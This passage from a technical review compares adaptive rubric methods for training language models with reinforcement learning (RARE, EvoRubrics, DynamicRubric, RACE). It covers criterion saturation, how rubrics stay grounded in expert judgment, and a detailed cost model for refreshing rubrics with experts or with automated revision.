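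The experiment tested replacement criteria that penalize an observed flaw, ones that reward a desired quality, and a mix of the two. The penalizing criteria give full marks when the flaw is absent and fewer points the worse it is, so no weights are negative. The table also includes a version of RARE that periodically revises one rubric shared by all prompts of a video type, and two methods from other teams. One is the rule that the developers of DR Tulu, a model for research reports, used to add criteria during training, and the other is MPO (Meta Policy Optimization).

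| Training | Score | Change from the matching static rubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.66 | – |
| Static rubric for each prompt | 71.98 | – |
| RARE, penalizing flaws | 75.80 | +3.82 |
| RARE, rewarding qualities | 73.96 | +1.98 |
| RARE, mixed | 74.63 | +2.65 |
| DR Tulu's rule, adapted | 70.37 | −1.61 |
| Static rubric shared by all prompts | 72.81 | – |
| RARE, revising the shared rubric | 73.89 | +1.08 |
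| MPO, adapted | 71.61 | −1.20 |

Training on static per-prompt rubrics raised the score by 8.3 points, and replacing saturated criteria with flaw-based ones added another 3.8, making the gain 46% larger. Flaw-based criteria probably did best because they separated answers more often. They restored some spread among the eight answers in 78.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for criteria that reward a quality. In mixed updates, where both kinds graded the same answers, the flaw-based criteria produced 19.4% more variance.

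GPT-5.4 wrote the original rubrics and their replacements and graded the final test, so the gain might partly reflect the policy learning to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly. Five computer science PhD students provided a better check by comparing 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had written them. Three students rated each pair. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the static-rubric script in 13, with nine ties or split votes. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives RARE a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. This is good evidence that ordinary readers prefer RARE's scripts. No screenwriters or directors took part, and they might look for different things.

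The comparison with larger models is less convincing. RARE's 4-billion-parameter policy outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 67.4. But Sonnet's low marks are mostly for coverage of the request, pacing and the ending, the three measures the judge must fail when a script breaks off early. Scripts were limited to 8,192 tokens, so Sonnet's may have been too long to finish.

Flaw-based replacement also beat static rubrics on two other text tasks, but by less. The score on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10. The score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general text generation, rose from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5. Each result comes from one training run.

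### How quickly criteria wore out

GPT-5.4 wrote the initial rubrics to distinguish between scripts written by the untrained policy, so few of their criteria should have been saturated at the start. Tian and colleagues found that the share of initial criteria that had saturated at least once rose faster later in training.

In the flaw-based runs, 3,336 of about 10,700 groups (31%) triggered a replacement. Each prompt came up twice, and about 940 of those replacements seem to have happened on the first pass. By a rough estimate from these counts, 18% of groups had a saturated criterion on the first pass and 45% on the second. The second figure includes some groups where a replacement criterion had itself saturated. Of the replacement criteria that left room for improvement when they were introduced, 24.5% gave all eight scripts full marks on the second pass.

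Once RARE removes a criterion, the policy can fail it without losing any reward. Tian and colleagues checked whether it did by having the policy write new scripts for the prompts from those 940 early replacements.

| | End of first pass | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that fully met the removed criteria | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Groups in which some script fell short on a removed criterion | 44.0% | 33.7% |
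| Groups in which some script fell short on a new criterion | 53.4% | 43.4% |

The policy got slightly better at the earlier requirements instead of unlearning them. But in a third of the groups, the removed criteria were no longer saturated at the end of training, and most would have provided a training signal again. The share of groups with room for improvement was only about 10 percentage points higher under the new criteria than under the ones they replaced.

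Eight answers are a small sample, as with filtering prompts by pass rate, so RARE can easily drop a criterion that the policy still fails one time in ten. Smaller groups make this worse. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight answers, 13.2% of apparent saturations were false. A simple precaution would be to replace a criterion only after it has saturated on two visits to the same prompt.

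### Revising criteria that still work

Two other methods of updating rubrics did worse than leaving them unchanged. DR Tulu's rule keeps the initial criteria and adds new ones on which scores vary widely, while MPO periodically rewrites a shared rubric. Tian and colleagues argue that methods like these can change or drop criteria that still distinguish between answers, and that RARE does better because it keeps those criteria unchanged.

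This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. DR Tulu's rule always keeps the initial criteria, so rewriting them can't explain its lower score, but diluting them might. If a rubric starts with six criteria of equal weight and the rule adds five from earlier visits and five new ones, the initial six carry only 38% of the points, even if they are the most important. Choosing criteria by how widely they spread scores may also favour those the judge grades inconsistently.

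RARE's own shared-rubric version is another reason for doubt. It can rewrite any criterion, including those that still work, and it gained 1.08 points with the same number of revisions as MPO. This version tests each revised rubric on at least 12 scripts before using it, and rejects the revision if all the scripts get the same score or the average score changes by more than 0.35. Those checks could matter as much as which criteria it changes.

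Much of both methods' shortfall came from 2D animation, where DR Tulu's rule lost 3.3 points and MPO lost 2.8. In 3D and stop-motion, DR Tulu's rule was slightly ahead of the static rubrics. Tian and colleagues adapted both methods to a new task, and the methods' original developers might have tuned them better. Still, the results show that an automatic revision can make a rubric worse. To find out whether protecting working criteria is what helps RARE, someone would have to let it replace any criterion and keep everything else the same.

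Tian and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a good revision helps. They made two copies of the policy at the first revision of the shared rubric, then continued training one with the old rubric and the other with the revised version. The copy trained with the revised rubric was 0.12 points ahead after five steps and 0.79 points ahead after 20.

### EvoRubrics: a rubric writer that learns

RARE depends on GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the policy. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rubric writer of the same size as the policy. Both start from the same Qwen3 model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. At every training step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question, and the rubric writer produces four rubrics from the question alone. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades every answer with every rubric. Each answer's reward is its average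 score across the four rubrics.

GRPO then trains the rubric writer too, comparing the four rubrics with one another:

rubric's reward = ¼ × (spread + variety + similarity + usefulness)

Spread is the standard deviation of the scores the rubric gives the four answers, so it is zero whether every answer fails the whole rubric or every answer passes it. Variety measures how much the criteria differ in meaning, to discourage rubrics that repeat the same criterion in different words.

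The similarity and usefulness rewards are the safeguards against arbitrary criteria, and both depend on the physicians' HealthBench rubric for the same question. The similarity reward is the judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the generated rubric matches the physicians' rubric, divided by 10. For the usefulness reward, the policy revises its answers using the generated rubric, and the reward is how much their scores rise on the physicians' rubric.

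Ding and colleagues trained on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations and tested on the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO, which kept the physicians' rubrics unchanged. The table shows the percentage of available points earned on HealthBench Hard and RaR-Medicine, a medical test with model-written rubrics. It also shows how often answers met every constraint in FollowBench, a general test of instruction following.

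| Training | HealthBench Hard, 4B | HealthBench Hard, 8B | RaR-Medicine, 4B | RaR-Medicine, 8B | FollowBench, 4B | FollowBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 25.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 47.8 | 23.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting point for the rows below) | 23.8 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 56.5 | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Physicians' rubrics, static | 27.8 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 42.3 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 63.0 |
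| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | – | 41.7 | – | 34.5 | – |

Training directly on the physicians' rubrics gave lower HealthBench scores than training on generated ones, even though the physicians' rubrics grade the test. One likely reason is that the generated rubrics provide more verdicts. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, while four generated rubrics have about 40 in total. Averaging over 40 verdicts reduces the effect of judging errors and makes ties between answers less likely. Ding and colleagues also tried reduced versions of the method, including one in which the rubric writer received no training. On the 4-billion-parameter model, these versions scored between 29.1 and 34.5, compared with 27.8 for the physicians' rubrics. So some of the advantage doesn't come from training the rubric writer to keep up with the policy.

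The 3.9-point lead on the 8-billion-parameter model is more believable than the 8.9-point lead on the smaller one, because each experiment ran only once and the smaller model's results varied widely between methods. When the team trained the smaller model with a version of Rezaei and colleagues' method, its score on HealthBench Hard fell to 8.0, while the larger model reached 37.7 with the same method.

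Removing the physicians' rubrics from the reward lowered the score by only 2.6 points on HealthBench Hard, but by 18.8 on RaR-Medicine and 19.4 on FollowBench. Static training on the physicians' rubrics did about as badly on those last two tests, so the drop isn't unique to self-made criteria. Still, on the 4-billion-parameter model, only the version that both trained the rubric writer and kept the physicians' rubrics in the reward beat the untrained model on every test in the table.

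### Does a newer rubric writer help?

EvoRubrics updates its rubric writer at every step, but Ding and colleagues didn't compare an up-to-date writer with an older trained one. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (July 2026) makes that comparison. Its method, DynamicRubric, shows the rubric writer the policy's answers and trains the two models in turn. After one round of training for each model, the researchers trained two copies of the policy further, one with the existing rubric writer and the other with a version trained further on the improved policy's answers. The copy trained with the updated writer improved more on all four tests of open-ended writing and conversation.

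The updated writer had also had more training, which could explain its advantage. A second comparison controls for this by giving two writers the same extra training, one on the original policy's answers and one on the improved policy's. Training on the newer answers made the writer better at picking the preferred answer in preference tests, while training on the older answers sometimes made it worse. This comparison measured the writer's accuracy, not the performance of a policy trained with it. The two results make a reasonable case for keeping the writer up to date, although they cover only one round of updating.

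### Waiting until the scores stop separating answers

Updating rubrics at every step may be wasteful if the current ones still work. Chen and colleagues found many groups with tied scores when policy and rubric training alternated on a fixed schedule, so they propose RACE (October 2026). In RACE, a single Qwen3-8B model acts as both policy and rubric writer. It trains as a policy until many groups have high scores with little spread, then as a rubric writer until its rubrics stop improving.

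| Schedule | Average on eight tests of the policy | Rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| RACE with fixed thresholds | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps each | 71.3 | 44.3 |

Waiting for saturation beat the fixed schedule by 1.7 points. But RACE also adjusts its thresholds to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12, so it switches much more often than every 50 steps. Without these adjustments, the lead falls to 0.8 points. A fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would have been a fairer comparison. The eight tests cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge, so they provide little evidence about the open-ended answers that rubrics are for.

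RACE reduced ties but didn't eliminate them. Over the whole run, 24.5% of groups tied exactly, compared with 27% to 44% on the fixed schedule. Policy phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second, which suggests that a better policy exhausts its rubrics sooner.

### What still ties the criteria to expert judgment

All four methods can make a rubric separate answers, but the rubric can still favor the worse ones. If six of eight answers meet a criterion, the opposite criterion, which the other two meet, produces just as much spread. Identifying the better answers therefore requires evidence other than the spread in scores.

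| Method | Who writes new criteria | What decides which answers are better |
|---|---|---|
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's own judgment |
| EvoRubrics | a trained rubric writer | physicians' rubrics for the same questions |
| DynamicRubric | a trained rubric writer | separate sets of answers ranked in advance |
| RACE | the policy model itself | the old rubric's ranking of two answers |

RACE has the weakest link to outside judgment. When a rubric fails to separate a varied group of answers, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between them while keeping their order. If the old scores were 0.80 and 0.78, one mistaken verdict could have decided that order. If all the answers tied, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule picks the "better" answer, and the rubric writer learns to write criteria that favor it.

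DynamicRubric has a firmer basis, because it applies each new rubric to seven answers already ranked from best to worst and rewards the rubric writer for reproducing the ranking. In principle, experts could supply those rankings and so guide the rubrics without writing any criteria. But removing the ranked answers lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy on preference tests only from 58.1% to 56.9%, so most of its ability to tell better answers from worse seems to have come from elsewhere, presumably the underlying model.

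EvoRubrics is the only one of the four directly connected to expert-written criteria, and it still produces some bad criteria. Ding and colleagues print a rubric from training for a question about severe throat swelling, where the user asks for urgent warning signs. The rubric deducts 7 points for listing stridor (noisy breathing from a narrowed airway) and similar signs, and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. An answer that included both and met every positive criterion would score 19 out of 32, while omitting them could raise the score to 32. The similarity rating may miss this error, because a rubric that deducts points where it should award them still covers the right topics. Usefulness is more likely to catch it, since answers revised to suit this rubric should lose points on the physicians' version.

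The connection to the physicians' rubric also becomes a problem once the policy meets all of its criteria. Suppose one generated rubric copies those criteria. All four answers get full marks, so its spread is 0 and its similarity is 1. A more demanding rubric might have a spread of 0.15 and a similarity of 0.7. Neither can raise the answers' scores on the physicians' rubric, so usefulness is 0 at best. If the two are equally varied, the copy scores higher (1.00 against 0.85 before dividing by four), and training favours it even though it no longer separates better answers from worse ones. Ding and colleagues' policies were far from full marks on HealthBench Hard, so their experiment doesn't show how the method behaves when a policy reaches them. Physicians would need to update their rubrics before that happened.

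RARE would raise a different problem with expert-written rubrics, because each new criterion is worth as many points as the one it replaces. Suppose a physician gives 10 points for telling someone with a swollen throat to call an ambulance. Once all eight answers do so, GPT-5.4 might replace that criterion with one that gives 10 points for explaining why an antihistamine isn't enough. The physician never judged that explanation to be worth as much as the ambulance advice, and the policy could leave out the advice without losing points. A relapse rate of one in ten, like that of the removed criteria in the script experiment, would be unacceptable for the ambulance advice.

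A safer version would keep the expert's criterion and add the new one with a smaller weight. A saturated criterion does no harm under GRPO, and it starts to count again as soon as one answer fails it. The main drawback is the extra judging. The poor result for DR Tulu's rule suggests that added criteria can crowd out the original ones, so the total weight of the added criteria would need a limit.

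Experts could also check a sample of the new criteria. The flaw-based runs of RARE produced 5,273 replacements, too many for most teams to review in full. If about 6% were unsound, the share of PRBench criteria that reviewers disagreed with, a random sample of 200 would put the rate between about 3% and 9%. That is precise enough to decide whether to trust the rubric writer, but most of the unsound criteria would fall outside the sample and stay in use. Experts could catch the errors that affect training most by starting with the replacements worth the most points.

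## What each method costs in expert time and computing

An expert would need about 17 hours to check 200 of RARE's replacement criteria, at five minutes each. Most other ways of making rubrics demanding again take far more expert time. Comparing the methods requires assumptions, especially about pay and prices, because the published figures on expert hours come from benchmarks and those on model calls come from training experiments.

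### What a rubric costs to write

The cheapest expert rubrics with a published cost come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026). Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, which is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at the study's rate of $100 an hour. This excludes the work of constructing the cases.

At the other extreme, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 prompts that ask for research reports, or about 28 hours per prompt and more than an hour for each of the 2,593 criteria. One person wrote the prompt and criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made a final check. They used no model-written drafts.

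For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had scientists and business professionals write tasks that call for a multi-page report. Each task took its writer 10 to 20 hours, including the time to write about 31 criteria and grade three model answers. This excludes the reviewers' time, which probably wasn't small, because they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Wang, Jung and colleagues don't give the hourly rate, but they say it often exceeded what a full-time job in the same field pays.

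These figures differ by a factor of nearly 100, mostly because they cover different work. The budget below is for shorter tasks, like those in PRBench (Akyürek et al.), where a second expert also reviewed each item. It allows half an hour for writing a prompt and trying it on a model, two hours for the rubric and one hour for the review. At $100 an hour, each item costs $350. Tasks like ProfBench's would cost several times as much.

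A blind second solve takes extra expert time. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, experts redid 96 tasks in an average of 1.37 hours each and found minor problems in 10% of them, or about 14 hours of work per problem found. The 14-hour figure understates the check's value because the team then applied the fixes to the rest of the benchmark.

### What a rejected attempt costs

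In adversarial collection, experts also spend time on prompts that current models answer well. For Humanity's Last Exam, writers made an average of 5.4 attempts for each question that the models answered incorrectly, and 28 for each question that the organizers published.

The exam's later scores suggest that questions models can't answer are getting harder to find. By February 2026, the best model answered 38% of the published questions correctly. If those questions are typical of the ones earlier models got wrong, the same mix of submissions today would include only 62% as many questions that the best model fails, and the acceptance rate would fall from 19% to about 12%. This estimate is inferred from scores and doesn't measure how long writers take. Writers may also learn where new models are weak, which would slow the decline.

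The budget first assumes an acceptance rate of 20%, then 10%. At the exam's rate of decline, that drop would take about a year and a half.

### Four formulas

In each formula, N is the number of prompts a team wants to end up with. For a hard subset that keeps a fraction f of its items,

hours = N ÷ f × (prompt + rubric + review)

PRBench Hard kept half of its full set, so it took two finished items to get each hard one. HealthBench Hard kept a fifth of its full set, so it took five. A team that already has the items only needs to generate model answers and grade them.

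For adversarial collection with an acceptance rate r,

hours = N × (attempt ÷ r + rubric + review)

This assumes that the expert can tell whether the model failed before writing the rubric. Humanity's Last Exam could do this automatically because its questions have short answers. For an open-ended task, the expert has to read the model's answer and decide whether it is bad enough. FrontierScience's writers instead scored the models' answers with the rubric, so they had to write it before the test. In that case,

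hours = N × ((attempt + rubric) ÷ r + review)

Expert revision uses existing prompts. If the expert finds something worth adding in a share y of readings,

hours per round = N × (reading ÷ y + writing + review)

Experts have done similar work for two other benchmarks. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), an AI model wrote most of the rubrics from a senior auditor's examples, and accountants then checked the rubrics against several models' submissions and revised them. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark, but that total doesn't separate revision from other work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent about 150 hours correcting model-drafted rubrics over two rounds.

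The budget allows 20 minutes each for reading a set of strong answers, writing new criteria and having a second expert review them. The clinicians needed about 20 minutes for a whole rubric. Setting y to one third, the rate of the most active reviewer in Nagar and colleagues' hospital study, is optimistic.

Automated revision needs no expert hours, so its formula is in dollars:

cost = N × passes × extra calls per visit × price per call + extra GPU hours × price per hour

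### Counting the model calls

Ding and colleagues report that each training step of EvoRubrics needs about 80 judge calls for four questions, or 20 per question. Ordinary GRPO with the physicians' rubrics needs 32 calls for eight questions, or four per question. Grading four answers with four rubrics accounts for 16 of EvoRubrics' 20 calls per question. The other four are probably for rating how similar each generated rubric is to the physicians' rubric.

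The count seems to leave out the usefulness reward, which requires the judge to grade a revision of every answer for every rubric. This adds at least 16 judge calls per question.

Ding and colleagues report that 500 steps of EvoRubrics took 60.5 hours on eight A100 GPUs, 78% more than the 33.9 hours for ordinary GRPO. But each EvoRubrics step covers half as many questions. If the timed runs used the same batch sizes as those used for the call counts, EvoRubrics took about 3.6 times as long per question.

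RARE appears to need much less computing, because it revises a rubric only when a criterion saturates. Tian and colleagues counted 85,504 calls for static training and 6,672 more for revision, an increase of 7.8%. The call count understates the extra work, because an ordinary call grades one script, while each revision takes two calls that each process all eight scripts. Revision therefore adds 62% to the number of scripts processed. The version that revises one shared rubric per video type needed only 255 extra calls for all 5,393 prompts.

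Rezaei and colleagues grade 16 answers per prompt. Their method also compares eight pairs of answers and then merges duplicate criteria, which adds about nine calls each time a prompt comes up. It also adds about eight criteria to each prompt's rubric, so the ordinary grading calls take a little more computing.

The next table shows the cost of the extra calls for 1,000 prompts, based on the number of passes each method makes, at assumed prices of $2 per million tokens read, $10 per million tokens written and $2 per GPU hour. Each call reads 1,000 tokens for every answer it covers, plus 2,000 tokens of instructions and criteria, and writes 1,000 tokens. Grading one answer therefore costs 1.6 cents.

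| Method | Passes | Extra calls | Cost of calls | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARE | 2 | 1,250 | $40 | not reported |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 3 | 27,000 | $470 | 53 hours ($110) |
| EvoRubrics | 1 | 16,000 | $250 | 174 hours ($350) |

The GPU time for Rezaei and colleagues' method comes from Ding and colleagues' re-run, which used only four answers per question, so the original settings would need more GPU time. The EvoRubrics row uses the published call count. Grading the revised answers would add about $260. The judge's instructions also cover one criterion at a time, and if each criterion requires a separate call, the total could approach $5,000.

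The choice of judge can affect the cost even more. Wang, Jung and colleagues paid $41.46 for one set of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 for the same set from an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The cheaper judge scored only 1.5 points worse on their combined measure of accuracy and bias. Long answers cost more to judge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, judging each report with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost an average of $0.27. If every extra call cost that much, the 27,000 calls in the table would cost about $7,400.

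### A budget for 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team wants 1,000 prompts on which models again have room to improve their rubric scores. In the last column, each method's success rate is half as high, as might happen when models improve.

| Method | Success rate | Expert hours per prompt | Total cost | Cost at half the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset, items already paid for | 50% | 0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
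| Hard subset, new items | 50% | 7.0 | $700,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Adversarial, rubric after the test | 20% | 5.5 | $550,000 | $800,000 |
| Adversarial, rubric before the test | 20% | 13.5 | $1,350,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Expert revision, one round | 33% | 1.7 | $167,000 | $267,000 |
| Automated revision | 78% | 0 | $40–600 | $80–1,200 |

The first row covers running 20 models on 2,000 existing items and having a judge grade the answers. The 78% in the last row is the share of RARE's flaw-based revisions that restored a spread in scores. The last column shows the figures if each revision takes twice as many tries.

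Sorting the team's existing items by difficulty costs about a dollar per prompt, so it is the obvious first choice. Writing new items and discarding half of them makes little sense, because the team pays for a complete rubric and review before it knows whether an item is hard. If the team kept only one in five, the ratio for HealthBench Hard, 1,000 hard items would cost $1.75 million.

In adversarial collection, the order of the work affects cost more than the acceptance rate does. Writing the rubric before testing the prompt costs $1.35 million at 20% acceptance, while writing it afterwards costs $800,000 even at 10%. A team could therefore save a lot by having experts judge the model's first answers without a rubric and write rubrics only for prompts that look hard enough, though some of those would turn out to be easier than they seemed.

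Methods that discard finished rubrics are the most sensitive to model progress. When the acceptance rate halves, a hard subset of new items takes twice as much expert time, and adversarial collection with the rubric written first takes 93% more. Writing the rubric afterwards limits the increase to 45% at first. But if the acceptance rate fell to 5%, failed and successful attempts together would take 10 of the 13 hours per prompt, and further declines would increase the total almost in proportion.

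Expert revision now takes 60% more expert time, but still less than half as much as the fastest way to collect new prompts. It also has a limit that is easy to miss in the formula. If the experts can no longer find anything to add, y is zero and more reading won't help.

The dollar figures depend heavily on expert pay. At $200 an hour, the cost of all expert work doubles, while the cost of automated revision stays the same. The ranking of the expert methods depends on the assumed hours, not on pay. Expert revision would cost as much as adversarial collection with the rubric written afterwards only if it took more than three times as long as assumed.

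The budget also leaves out having a second expert solve each prompt blind. At the 1.37 hours per task in *APEX-Agents*, this would add $137,000 for 1,000 prompts. Adversarial sets need this check most, because selecting prompts that models fail also tends to select flawed ones. At a 20% acceptance rate, the check would raise the cost of an adversarial set by a quarter.

### How often to pay again

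Refreshing benchmarks about once a year seems reasonable, though how long they last varies. OpenAI's models used up half of HealthBench Hard's extra headroom in three months, while PRBench's law subset seems to have lasted nearly a year.

Repeating a method costs more each time if its success rate keeps falling. For example, adversarially collecting 1,000 prompts would cost $550,000 at an acceptance rate of 20%, $800,000 at 10% and $1.3 million at 5%. Sorting stays cheap as long as there are items left to sort.

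In training, criteria can stop separating answers within a single run. About a quarter of RARE's flaw-based replacement criteria that had left room for improvement were saturated by the second pass, and Tian and colleagues report 34.1% for replacements that reward a quality. If the flaw-based criteria kept saturating at the lower rate, more than half would be saturated within three passes. Experts would then have to revise rubrics repeatedly during the run, at $167,000 or more per round.

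Developers could save money by having a model write the replacements and experts check them all. At RARE's rate, two passes through 1,000 prompts produce about 980 new criteria. Checking each for five minutes would take 82 hours and cost about $8,200, a twentieth of the cost of one round of expert revision. Experts correcting the model's ideas might still miss what the model left out. If they did the checking between passes, the policy would already have learned from each new criterion once, unless the developer held the criterion back until the next pass.
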